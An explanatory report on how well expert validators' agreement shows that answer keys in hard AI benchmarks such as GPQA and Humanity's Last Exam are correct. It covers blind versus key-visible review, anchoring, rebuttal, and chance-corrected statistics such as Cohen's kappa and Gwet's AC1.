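# How reliable are expert answers to hard benchmark questions? Agreement between experts and the effect of web search

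## Why hard questions are difficult to check

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers. Researchers put the questions to an AI system and report the percentage of its responses that match the recorded answers. They use this percentage to rank systems or track progress from year to year. In doing so, they assume that the recorded answers are right. Anyone with a textbook can check the answers to school-level questions. But few people outside one narrow specialism could answer the hardest questions now in use, so it is much less clear who could check those answers, or how.

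In this report, an *item* is a question together with its *answer key* (the answer the benchmark counts as correct) and its written rationale, if it has one. The *question writer* is the expert who wrote the question and supplied the key. An *expert validator* is a second expert in the same field who answers or reviews the question. An *annotator* is anyone who supplies answers or labels.

Three benchmarks of very hard questions provide most of the evidence:

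- GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of 448 four-option questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). "Google-proof" means that skilled non-experts, highly trained people from other fields, mostly get a question wrong even with free use of the web.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions in more than a hundred subjects, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.
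- FrontierMath is a set of original problems in advanced mathematics, 338 of them since a revision in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the page on which that research organisation documents the benchmark.

One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. The bone is small, paired and oval, and is embedded in the tissue where a tail muscle inserts. The answer is a single number, but checking it would require a bird anatomist, and probably one who has looked at that bone.

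### Why one specialist's key needs a second opinion

Once a benchmark has an answer key, scoring only checks whether responses match it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching between the response and the key. HLE uses a language model as the judge because a correct answer can take several equivalent forms, but the model is told not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the one in the key. A system that answers correctly therefore gets no credit if the key is wrong.

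Specialists make mistakes, and the way hard benchmarks are built favors questions with wrong answer keys. Contributors to HLE first had to try their questions on several of the leading models at the time. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. The HLE consortium logged more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions survived. If a writer's answer is wrong and the models answer correctly, the software records their answers as failures and the question passes as a hard one. Filtering for difficulty therefore also selects, to some extent, for wrong answer keys, and only human review can distinguish these questions from hard ones. Contributors were also competing for prizes of $5,000 for each of the fifty best questions and $500 for each of the next five hundred.

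A few wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key matter more as scores rise. Vals AI, a testing firm, reports results on a selection of 198 GPQA questions on its *GPQA Diamond* page. On 1 September 2026, the page listed the best model at 95.45% and the third best at 94.70%. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so two wrong answers in the key could account for the whole gap.

So someone other than the writer has to check the question. How much weight that person's opinion deserves depends on four concepts that people easily confuse.

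### Agreement, accuracy, reliability and validity

The next item is much easier than those above, so its answer is not in doubt. *At about what temperature does water boil in an open pot in La Paz, Bolivia: 78, 88, 100 or 112 °C?* The right answer is 88 °C, because La Paz lies roughly 3,600 metres above sea level, where the air pressure is about a third lower than on the coast.

*Agreement* means that two people give the same answer. *Inter-annotator agreement* is how often this happens when people work independently on the same items. Counting it requires no knowledge of Bolivia or of physics; a clerk could do it. *Accuracy* means that an answer matches the truth, and to count that, someone has to know the truth. The writer's key and a validator's answer can combine in several ways:

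| Answer key | Validator's answer | Do they agree? | Is the key right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 °C | 88 °C | yes | yes |
| 100 °C | 100 °C | yes | no |
| 88 °C | 100 °C | no | yes |
| 100 °C | 88 °C | no | no |

A benchmark organiser sees the first three columns and wants to know the fourth, but cannot infer it from the third. In the second row, both experts remember from school that water boils at 100 °C, and neither considers altitude. In the third row, the key is correct and the validator has been careless. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement statistics, compare annotators to witnesses. Outsiders struggle to establish what happened when witnesses contradict each other, but even witnesses who agree may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

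A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result. If the organiser put the La Paz question to ten more physicists, then to another ten a month later, and nearly all of them said 100 °C, the result would be highly reliable but wrong. Artstein (2012), in a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a mercury thermometer that is badly calibrated but gives consistent readings. Agreement is the usual evidence for reliability. Artstein and Poesio reason that if different annotators consistently produce similar results, they have probably understood the instructions in the same way and will keep applying them that way. This inference holds only if the annotators worked independently on the same material, and a validator who read the answer key before answering did not work independently.

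*Validity* means that a measurement captures what its users intend it to measure. Suppose a physics benchmark asks for the boiling point of water in La Paz, and the key correctly gives 88 °C. A physicist who can calculate the boiling point at any pressure, but who believes that La Paz is on the coast, answers 100 °C and is marked wrong. The item has tested geography, even though its key is right. Bean and colleagues define *construct validity* as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. They found that 53.4% of the papers in their review offered evidence of it for their own benchmark.

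Artstein and Poesio use "validity" differently, to mean that a labelling scheme captures the truth about the phenomenon under study. For a benchmark with fixed answers, this is close to accuracy as used in the La Paz example. Below, "accurate" and "inaccurate" describe a key, and "validity" refers to what the benchmark as a whole measures. A *sound item* is one with a well-posed question and a correct key.

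A benchmark can have sound questions and still be invalid. Five hundred questions about boiling points, for example, would be a poor test of physics even if every answer key were correct and the experts all agreed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in the evaluation of language models, states that reliability is necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it was supposed to cover. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists annotator error among the problems that make benchmarks less reliable, and adds that reliable benchmarks are only a means to reliable estimates of what models can do. Checking answer keys is therefore only part of validating a benchmark, but it is a necessary part, because a score against wrong keys is hard to interpret whatever the questions cover.

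### Where voting works and where it fails

Many kinds of labels can be checked cheaply by collecting several opinions and taking the majority. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested this method in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market where people do small tasks for small payments. In one task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose among three senses: the head of a company, the head of a country other than the United States, or the President of the United States. Ten workers labelled each passage, and their majority vote matched the expert label for all but one passage (99.4% agreement). That passage was about the Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya. The expert label wrongly classed him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers rejected it.

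Non-experts in the study corrected an expert answer key, and the 21,690 labels from its five tasks cost $25.82. On a task where people rated the emotions in newspaper headlines, the average of four non-experts agreed with the experts about as well as a single expert did, though for fear even ten non-experts fell short. The method worked slightly less well on a subtler judgment, whether one sentence followed from another. Ten non-experts voting together reached 89.7% accuracy, while experts in earlier studies had agreed with one another on 91% to 96% of cases.

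Majority voting can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often each annotator is right. If annotators answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8 this is about 0.90, and with nine voters it rises to 0.98. At *p* = 0.4, three voters are right only 35% of the time and nine voters 27% of the time, so adding voters makes the result worse. With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes because wrong votes may be split, but it still needs more votes than the most popular wrong answer. On GPQA, skilled non-experts reached 34% accuracy with web access, so there was no guarantee that the right answer would win a vote among them. The formula also assumes that annotators err independently. If the physicists all forget about altitude, adding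 more of them doesn't correct the mistake. Statisticians call such shared mistakes *correlated errors*.

Letting only experts vote on answers is difficult because experts are scarce and expensive. HLE drew on nearly 1,000 contributors for more than a hundred subjects, or fewer than ten per subject on average. Even those few may not know the topic of a given question, since a subject such as ecology covers far more than the anatomy of a hummingbird's tail. GPQA, which has a few hundred questions, cost about $120,000 to produce and paid experts almost $100 an hour on average.

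Two experts in the same subfield may not know the same things. The HLE consortium reports that several times during the checking of HLE, one reviewer knew of something essential to an answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. On such a question, a majority vote of qualified reviewers could reject a correct answer. The same seems to be true in mathematics. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, teams of people attempted a sample of problems, and the average team solved about 30% after an adjustment for difficulty. Counting a problem as solved if any team had solved it raised the figure to 52%, which suggests that different teams solved different problems. The adjustment is unreliable, according to the article, because the same weighting would give one OpenAI model about 37%, when it had scored 19% on the full benchmark. Still, even a rough figure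 of 30% means that a second expert asked about such a problem will often give a wrong answer or none.

Hard questions also take a long time to check. According to Epoch AI, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. A validator can check an answer key quickly by reading the rationale and judging whether it is plausible, but this gives rather weak evidence compared with solving the problem from scratch. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the preprint that preceded the HLE consortium's article, estimate that a first-round review took three to five minutes. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. This rule is understandable given the 13,000 submissions to review, but it means that a reviewer's approval of a question often did not confirm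 its key.

When experts disagree on a hard question, there is seldom a higher authority who can settle it. Easier questions can be settled by any careful reader, as with what "president" means in a sentence about Egypt, or by a reference book, as with a school exam. The makers of hard benchmarks try to exclude questions that a reference book would settle, because a system could look up the answers, but this also removes the easiest way to check the answer keys. HLE even accepts questions from unpublished research and contributors' own experiments, which the HLE consortium acknowledges are often difficult for an outsider to verify. Mathematical answers are easier to check, because a proof can in principle end the dispute if someone has time to go through it.

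Disagreement can also arise when no fact is in dispute. Some HLE multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options. Some outside reviewers did not realise this and looked for sources to support an answer to the open question, so they were in effect answering a different question. Artstein and Poesio allow for this when they say that inconsistency between annotators shows either that some of them are wrong or that the scheme does not suit the material. A count of disagreements does not distinguish between these. Artstein warns in a later chapter on the subject that one overall coefficient may also hide differences in difficulty between items and differences between annotators. The earlier slides caution that agreement in one domain does not carry over to another, and HLE covers domains as different as mathematics and classical ballet.

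Expert agreement remains the main evidence of whether these answer keys are correct, which leaves two questions. The first is how many keys are right if validators match them on, say, seven items in ten. The second is what changes when annotators can search the web, since one may find a forgotten paper and two others may copy the same mistake from the same page.

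## How second experts validate a question

Some benchmark organisers show a validator only the question. Others also show the answer key and rationale, and a few add another expert's verdict. All of them may report the result as "agreement" or "disagreement", so a 70% agreement rate can mean quite different things depending on what the validators read before they answered.

Suppose the writer of the La Paz question mistakenly put 100 °C in the key. In *blind answering*, the validator receives only the question and its four options. A physicist who remembers the altitude picks 88 °C, and the organiser records a mismatch. In *review with the key in view*, the same physicist also receives the key and the writer's rationale that water boils when its vapour pressure reaches the pressure of the surrounding air, and that this happens at 100 °C. The physicist only has to say whether the item looks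 acceptable, and could easily approve it without considering the altitude, because the principle is correct and the number is familiar.

An objection can lead to *revision*, in which the writer changes the wording, the options or the answer key. Another validator then has to try the new version, because the earlier answers were to a different question. If the writer rejects the objection, some organisers allow a *rebuttal*. For example, the writer might reply that the question assumes standard pressure, and the objector then withdraws or maintains the objection. In *adjudication*, a third person decides between them.

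| Procedure | What the second expert has seen | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Blind answering | The question and any options | Answers that match the key |
| Blind answering, then disclosure | The same, followed by the key and rationale | Matches plus conceded mistakes |
| Review with the key in view | Question, key and rationale from the start | Approvals |
| Rebuttal | Also the writer's reply to the objection | Objections that survive the reply |
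| Adjudication | Usually the arguments of both sides | Items that a third person rejects |

### GPQA: answering before seeing the key

In GPQA, an expert wrote each question, its answer key and an explanation. A first expert validator answered the question without seeing the key or explanation, then read both and commented on the question. The writer could revise the question once in response, and a second expert validator then repeated the process. Three skilled non-experts also tried each question, but their scores help show whether it is Google-proof, not whether the key is correct.

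On the full collection, before any filtering, expert validators chose the keyed answer 65% of the time. Since there were four options, some of these matches will have been lucky guesses, which chance-corrected statistics try to allow for. The organisers then read through all the validators' comments. In 25% of the mismatches, the validator had admitted to a mistake or described how it came about. Counting those cases as agreement gives

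0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.7375, or about 74%.

The 74% is a *post-hoc agreement* rate, which counts agreement after the validator has seen the answer key and rationale and has had the chance to concede a mistake. This is reasonable because a slip such as a dropped minus sign is not evidence against the key, so it shouldn't count against the question once the validator has pointed it out. GPQA's criterion was also fairly strict, since a validator who said nothing after seeing the key did not count as conceding.

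But the adjustment can only raise agreement. A validator who answered differently could move into the agreeing group after reading the explanation, whereas one who had picked the keyed option by faulty reasoning stayed there. A concession also shows only that the validator accepts the keyed answer, not that the question is sound. One GPQA question concerned a quantum channel, a mathematical description of how noise changes a quantum state. Its wording attributed to a state certain operators that only a channel can have, and one of its formulas was also wrong. The first validator admitted to a careless mistake, said they liked the question a lot and gave no hint that it was defective. The second validator spotted the faulty wording and proposed a correction, but the question had already had its only revision, so the fault stayed in. A physicist who later contacted the organisers could still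 tell that the keyed option was right by checking which option met some general mathematical conditions.

The figure could also understate validators' mistakes. Some people do not admit an error even after seeing it, and others may not have had time to work out where they went wrong. The remaining 26% is therefore a mixture of wrong answer keys, unclear questions and mistakes that validators did not acknowledge.

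GPQA used the same idea to select its Diamond subset, the 198 questions on which most developers now report scores. A question could enter only if both expert validators chose the keyed answer, or if one did and the other conceded a clear, demonstrable mistake. This rule guarantees agreement within Diamond, so citing that agreement as evidence that the keys are correct would be circular. If each validator independently matched the key 65% of the time and conceded 25% of mismatches, 42% of all questions would pass with two matches (0.65²) and another 11% with one match and one concession (2 × 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.25). About a fifth of the passing questions would then depend on a concession. The real share is probably lower, because an easy or clearly worded question tends to produce two matches and a bad one two mismatches.

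### What the money buys

The GPQA budget of about $120,000 shows why organisers do not simply ask for more checking. At close to $100 an hour, the payments correspond roughly to 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of the three non-experts. That makes two hours, or about $200, per question. On this breakdown the second experts account for only half an hour of the two hours, and the non-experts for a full hour. GPQA thus spent about twice as much time on establishing that outsiders could not find the answer as on having insiders check it. (The non-experts in fact worked for over 35 minutes per question on average, partly because large bonuses depended on correct answers.)

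Fifteen minutes is not long for a question that a specialist wrote to be difficult. Giving each of two validators three hours, a modest amount for a FrontierMath problem, would bring the cost of validation alone to $600 per question, or about $270,000 for the 448 questions in GPQA's main set. Even with that money, organisers would struggle to find validators. Most people with the deepest expertise have good jobs and little need for extra income, so a benchmark depends on their interest in the work.

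The costs are higher for HLE. Giving each of its 13,000 submissions a single five-minute review would take nearly 1,100 hours and cost about $108,000 at GPQA's rate. A single 15-minute blind attempt at each would cost about $325,000. These costs explain much of why HLE's reviewers read the answers instead of working them out.

### What a visible key does to a reviewer

Reading the answer first saves time, but it may also change the reviewer's judgment through *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift towards something they have already seen. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) applies the idea to annotation, where people who receive a suggested label go through a different decision process and tend to accept the suggestion. In its experiment, non-experts who saw suggested labels for tweets accepted roughly 70% of them and agreed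 with one another more than people who saw none. They were also more accurate, presumably because the suggestions were good. Higher agreement among reviewers who have seen the answer could therefore mean that it helped them judge correctly, or that it led them all to the same mistake.

People do not always accept the answers they are shown. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators correcting a model's labels for video segments left only 24% of the segments unchanged and relabelled about half. According to the study, such editing does not rule out anchoring, since annotators may adjust the model's proposal without forming a view of their own. Reviewers have less room to adjust an answer key, because they usually have to accept or reject it whole.

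Expertise reduces anchoring, though it apparently doesn't eliminate it. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites psychological experiments in which domain experts also anchored, but less strongly than the participants in the earliest studies. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave clinicians 319 medical exam questions, each with a long answer from a language model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was wrong, according to the key, on 80% of them. The clinicians did not see the key, but they could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

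One clinician answered every question and agreed with the model on 69.1% of the first 149. The researchers then warned the clinicians that the model did badly on this set, with only 20% correct. On the remaining 170 questions, this clinician's agreement with the model fell to 57.6%, while agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. Nine other clinicians, who divided up a second set of answers to the same questions, showed almost no change (53.7% agreement with the model before the warning and 54.1% after). The researchers gave the warning partway through instead of assigning it at random, so the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones. The model's argument may have swayed one expert until the warning, but these results give little idea of how common such anchoring is.

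Recchia and colleagues also had 20 experts, 17 of them with a relevant PhD, validate GPQA Diamond. The validators read each question beside a worked solution that a language model had drafted from the question writer's explanation. The team marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the writers. Diamond questions had already passed review by two experts, so a low rate was likely whether or not seeing the answers anchored the validators. For several of the seven, one of the original GPQA validators had also doubted the answer.

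The effect of disclosure is clearer when the same person judges the same item before and after seeing the answer. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) recorded both judgments for a benchmark about the design of machine-learning experiments. Each item pairs an experiment proposal from a published paper with a copy to which a language model has added a flaw, and the correct answer is always the original. Validators with graduate training in the field compared the two without knowing which was which, and chose the sounder one or marked the comparison as unclear. They then saw the correct answer and a description of the flaw, and judged the item valid, ambiguous or invalid.

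| Choice before disclosure | Items | Valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original (matches the key) | 123 | 114 | 9 | 0 |
| The altered copy | 73 | 46 | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Before disclosure, 59% of the validators' choices matched the key, where chance would give 50%. After disclosure, the validators judged 79% of the items valid. The sample contained an unusually large share of items that strong models had failed. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. The same correction raises the match rate before disclosure to only about 62%. Readers would get a very different impression of the benchmark depending on which of these two figures an organiser published.

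In *Tampered ML*, validators chose the altered copy 73 times and then accepted the key in 46 of those cases (63%), compared with 25% in GPQA. This difference doesn't show that machine-learning researchers admit mistakes more readily than physicists, because post-hoc agreement depends heavily on how the organiser asks for it. GPQA relied on validators to describe their mistakes in their comments, while *Tampered ML* validators had to give a verdict on every item just after reading an explanation of what was supposed to be wrong with the altered copy.

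The table does not show how much of the rise is due to anchoring. Validators who had chosen the altered copy still declined to call the item valid in 27 of 73 cases, mostly because they thought the change was a defensible alternative or a matter of degree, so they were not just deferring to the key. Yet those who had picked the original never called an item invalid. Perhaps their items were better, or perhaps they had anchored on their own first choice. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to show some validators a false key with a plausible rationale and count how many accepted it. The medical questions came closest to this, but had no comparison group that answered unaided.

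### HLE: review first, solve later

HLE's two rounds of review mainly assessed whether a question suited the benchmark. In the first round, one to three people with a graduate degree in the field reviewed each question. They saw the answer and rationale, and scored the question from 0 ("discard") to 5 ("top-notch") based on its difficulty, its originality and how much revision it needed. According to the instructions, which Phan and colleagues reproduce, reviewers should check that the answer "makes sense as a possible response". A wrong answer could meet that standard, such as 100 °C for the boiling point of water in La Paz, where the altitude makes it lower. Reviewers who doubted an answer could choose "unsure", but no score indicated that a reviewer had solved the problem and reached the same answer. The five-minute rule did not require reviewers to do so on problems that would take longer.

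The organisers picked the most thorough of these reviewers for a second round and showed them the earlier feedback along with each question. The new scoring scale also referred to first-round scores. It described questions fit for inclusion as usually having scored 3 before, and its description of a top question included an earlier score of 4 or 5. Second-round reviewers therefore knew what the earlier reviewers had thought and roughly what score should follow. This is a sensible way to narrow thousands of submissions to a shortlist, and about 6,000 candidates remained at this stage, but it is a poor way to get a second opinion on an answer because the reviewers don't form their views independently.

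Two audits checked the answer keys, but accounts of the audits differ. Phan and colleagues report that each audit sampled 300 questions, and they describe the auditors as expert reviewers from leading research universities. The later journal article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, gives 200 questions per audit and describes the auditors as students from top American universities, recruited by the organisers to solve the questions in full. Question writers could respond to any objection, and the organisers passed each suspected error between writers and auditors until the two sides agreed.

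The organisers used the first audit to find common types of faulty question, such as open-ended questions, questions that depended on rounded numbers, and questions from people whose submissions reviewers had often rejected. They removed or revised similar questions throughout the set, then audited a fresh sample. From this they estimated an *expert disagreement rate* of 15.4%, the share of audited items for which reviewers still rejected the answer key at the end of the procedure.

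The 15.4% disagreement rate is stronger evidence than the review scores, since the auditors were supposed to solve the problems. No whole number of questions out of 200 or 300 gives exactly this rate (31 of 200 is 15.5%, and 46 of 300 is 15.3%), so the organisers presumably left some questions out or weighted the results. With samples of this size, chance alone could shift the rate by four or five percentage points either way. It is also unclear what "disagreement" means after everyone has reached a consensus. It could include confirmed errors, where the writer and auditor agreed that the answer key was wrong, and cases where they never reached a consensus. The HLE consortium does not give separate counts for the two.

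### The case for several reviewers and a rebuttal

In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18%. The organisers calculated that the rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. The HLE consortium cites this gap as a reason to use several reviewers and let the question's writer reply, since a lone dissenter may not know of a decades-old paper that confirms the answer.

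If every answer in a benchmark's key is correct, but each of three independent reviewers mistakenly objects to 4% of them, about 12% of the questions (1 − 0.96³) will draw at least one objection. A rule that flags a question whenever any reviewer objects therefore makes a benchmark look worse as more reviewers check it.

A lone dissenter may also be the only reviewer who has noticed a real mistake. If a key is wrong and each of three reviewers has an even chance of seeing it, at least one will object in 87.5% of cases, but two or more will object in only 50%. Organisers who require a second objection would therefore miss half the wrong keys instead of an eighth. In HLE's example, a forgotten paper vindicated the question's writer, but on another question the reviewer with the unusual knowledge could be the one who knows that the key is out of date. The harder and more obscure the question,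 the more likely it is that only one reviewer knows enough to object.

The gap between 18% and 25% does not show which rate is closer to the truth. The final count leaves out more than a quarter of the questions that drew a dissent, and whether it should depends on the reason in each case. Leaving a question out was right if the dissenter had overlooked the words "most plausible" and withdrew the objection, but it may have been wrong if two hurried colleagues outvoted the dissenter. Neither rate includes wrong answer keys that all the reviewers accepted.

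Rebuttal may also favour the writer, who has spent longer on the question than anyone else and can produce an argument at once, while the reviewer has to evaluate it in an unfamiliar part of the field. Contributors to HLE stood to win prize money, and anyone whose question was accepted could be a co-author of the paper. Where a question rests on the writer's own unpublished experiments, a reviewer may have nothing to check the reply against. The organisers who oversaw the exchange also had an interest in a low disagreement rate. Even when everyone acts in good faith, an unsure reviewer will often give way to a confident specialist, and an objection withdrawn for that reason looks the same as one that was resolved.

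Still, excluding the writer would lose information, because the writer is often the only person who can explain what an ambiguous phrase was meant to say or where a figure came from. Reviewers can test a reply that cites a paper or sets out a calculation, but not a bare claim that something "is well known in the field". Organisers could record which kind of reply ended each dispute. That record, or even a count of the objections that writers' replies removed from the two main audits, would make HLE's case for rebuttal much stronger. Without either, the 15.4% is best read as the rate of objections that remained after writers had replied.

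How much rebuttal favours the writer also depends on what happens when the writer and reviewer cannot agree. In *FrontierScience* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-style and research questions, reviewers read the question, answer and explanation together, as in HLE's first round. If the writer and reviewer disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or the question was dropped. A writer therefore gains nothing by refusing to give way, but a reviewer who gives way too easily can still let a wrong answer through. Because every remaining question has full agreement, an agreement rate for the finished set would be uninformative.

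Other teams keep contested questions and label them, so they don't have to settle disputes that the experts have not resolved. Recchia and colleagues had two experts review questions on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and one of them challenged 18 official answers. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about the relevant rule, and that the official answers were clearly better than the alternatives. The researchers marked all 18 as "inferior questions" so that users could leave them out. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an outside revision of HLE, also keeps disputed items in a separate set.

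### Recording a judgment before discussion

Several groups now try to record an independent judgment before anyone can influence it, though they hide different information from reviewers. In *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about scientific figures, one expert from the relevant discipline and one senior reviewer checked every task. The senior reviewer decided whether to accept each task without seeing the expert's decision, and *Sci-MMR* reports how often the two agreed before any adjudication. This prevents the reviewers from anchoring on each other, but both could still anchor on the reference answer because it was part of the review.

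*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of two sets of physics problems. Reviewers had to outline their own approach to each problem before they opened the reference solution and checked the statement, derivation and final answer. An outline takes much less time than a full solution and should reveal a fundamental difference in method, but it is less likely to expose a wrong factor of two at the end of a long calculation. Each problem had only one reviewer, so the audit does not measure agreement between reviewers.

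Adjudicators need similar precautions, because they usually come to a dispute after reading what everyone else thinks. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that people who review annotations can also anchor on them, and that reviewing is so tedious that they avoid the effort when they can. In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), which deals with labelling errors in language models' revised answers, the adjudicator first records a judgment with the raters' labels hidden. The labels then appear in random order and without names, and the adjudicator enters a final decision with a reason and a level of confidence. When the same cases were repeated without warning, the decisions were consistent in all 94 groups, although an adjudicator with a fixed misconception could be just as consistent.

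The equivalent for a hard question benchmark would be to have each validator answer blind, state a confidence level, read the key and rationale, and then give a verdict, with both the blind answer and the verdict recorded. Asking for a confidence level takes little effort and seems worthwhile. In the *Tampered ML* study, validators who were highly confident in their blind choice later called the item valid in 90% of cases, compared with 69% at medium confidence and 46% at low confidence. Blind solving takes the most work. Ebadian and colleagues had too few experts to get several opinions on each item, so they used one validator per item and covered more items. This gives a better estimate for the benchmark as a whole but less information about any single key.

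## Measuring agreement beyond chance

GPQA's expert validators matched the answer key on 65% of questions, while random guessing would have matched it on 25%. In *Tampered ML*, the validators who chose one of the two proposals matched the key in 123 of 196 cases, or 63%, while random guessing would have matched it in 50%. The two rates are almost equal, but the first is 40 percentage points above chance and the second only 13.

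*Percent agreement*, written *p*ₐ, is the share of items on which two people give the same label. Statisticians usually correct it by subtracting *p*ₑ, the agreement they would expect by chance, and dividing by the largest gain over chance that anyone could make:

coefficient = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. For GPQA the result is (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.53. For *Tampered ML* it is (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.26, about half the GPQA value.

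The correction for chance depends on an assumption about what people do when they don't know the answer. A validator who knew the keyed answer to 53% of the questions and guessed evenly among the options on the rest would match the key about 65% of the time. But experts seldom guess evenly, because they can often rule out an option or two. If every guess were between two remaining options, chance agreement would be 50% and GPQA's coefficient would fall to 0.30.

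### How the coefficients define chance

The main coefficients share this general form and differ mostly in *p*ₑ. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) sets out most of the formulas side by side. In the table, *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the shares of items that the first and second person put in category *k*, *π*ₖ is the share of both people's combined judgments in that category, and *q* is the number of categories.

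| Coefficient | Agreement expected by chance | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | not subtracted | A first look, or answers that nobody could match by luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ | The same two people judge every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Σ *π*ₖ² | Three or more judgments per item, the same number for each |
| Krippendorff's alpha | nearly the same as for Fleiss' kappa | Gaps in the data, or answers on a numerical scale |
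| Gwet's AC1 | Σ *π*ₖ(1 − *π*ₖ) / (*q* − 1) | Nearly all items fall in one category |

The calculation for GPQA set *p*ₑ to one divided by the number of options, which strictly gives a simpler coefficient, the G-index. Cohen's kappa instead uses how often each person picks each option, so *p*ₑ is Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ. If a benchmark's correct answers are spread evenly over options A to D, this sum is 0.25 even for a validator who always picks C, so the two coefficients are equal.

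Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting the pairs of reviewers who agree. Three reviewers form three pairs, so an item scores 1 if all three give the same verdict and 1/3 if they split two to one. The average score over all items is *p*ₐ.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In one example, two observers sort ten items into categories 0 and 1. They agree on six items, but alpha is only 0.095 because 14 of their 20 labels are 0, so they would often agree by chance.

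AC1 treats chance agreement differently. Gwet argues that people can agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some items. Nobody can observe which items those are, so the formula estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are spread over the categories. A more even spread gives a higher estimate.

### The kappa paradox

Audits of answer keys usually produce lopsided ratings, because most items are sound. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 items and each flags 10 as flawed, but only 3 items are flagged by both.

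| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer flags** | 3 | 7 |
| **First reviewer approves** | 7 | 83 |

The two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 items, and they agree on 86. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, because two people who approve nearly everything will mostly approve the same things. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.22. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.86 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.83. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.23, close to kappa.

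Gwet credits Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990) with describing this combination of high agreement and low kappa, known as the *kappa paradox*. In Gwet's example, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. They agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers such a value very hard to justify. To support AC1, Gwet simulates ratings in which 95% of cases are positive and each rater guesses on 5% of the cases. Kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 39%, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

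However, the simulation favours AC1 by design. Its raters were always right when they weren't guessing, and picked either answer with equal probability when they were. Gwet derived AC1 from this same model. Experts on hard questions also make confident mistakes, such as forgetting the altitude of La Paz. The negative value in Gwet's example is also less odd than it looks. One rater called two people negative and the other called five different people negative, so they agreed on no negative cases, which matters if the purpose was to find them.

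The same objection applies to the 100 audited items. Each reviewer still flags 10, but the number of shared flags varies:

| Shared flags | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If two reviewers each flagged ten items at random, they would share one flag on average, and their AC1 would be 0.78. The reviewers in the example scored 0.83, which is hardly better. AC1 mostly reflects the large number of items that both reviewers approve, so it is a poor measure of whether they can identify the flawed ones. Kappa is more informative for that purpose, and its low value here is a fair summary of the reviewers' performance.

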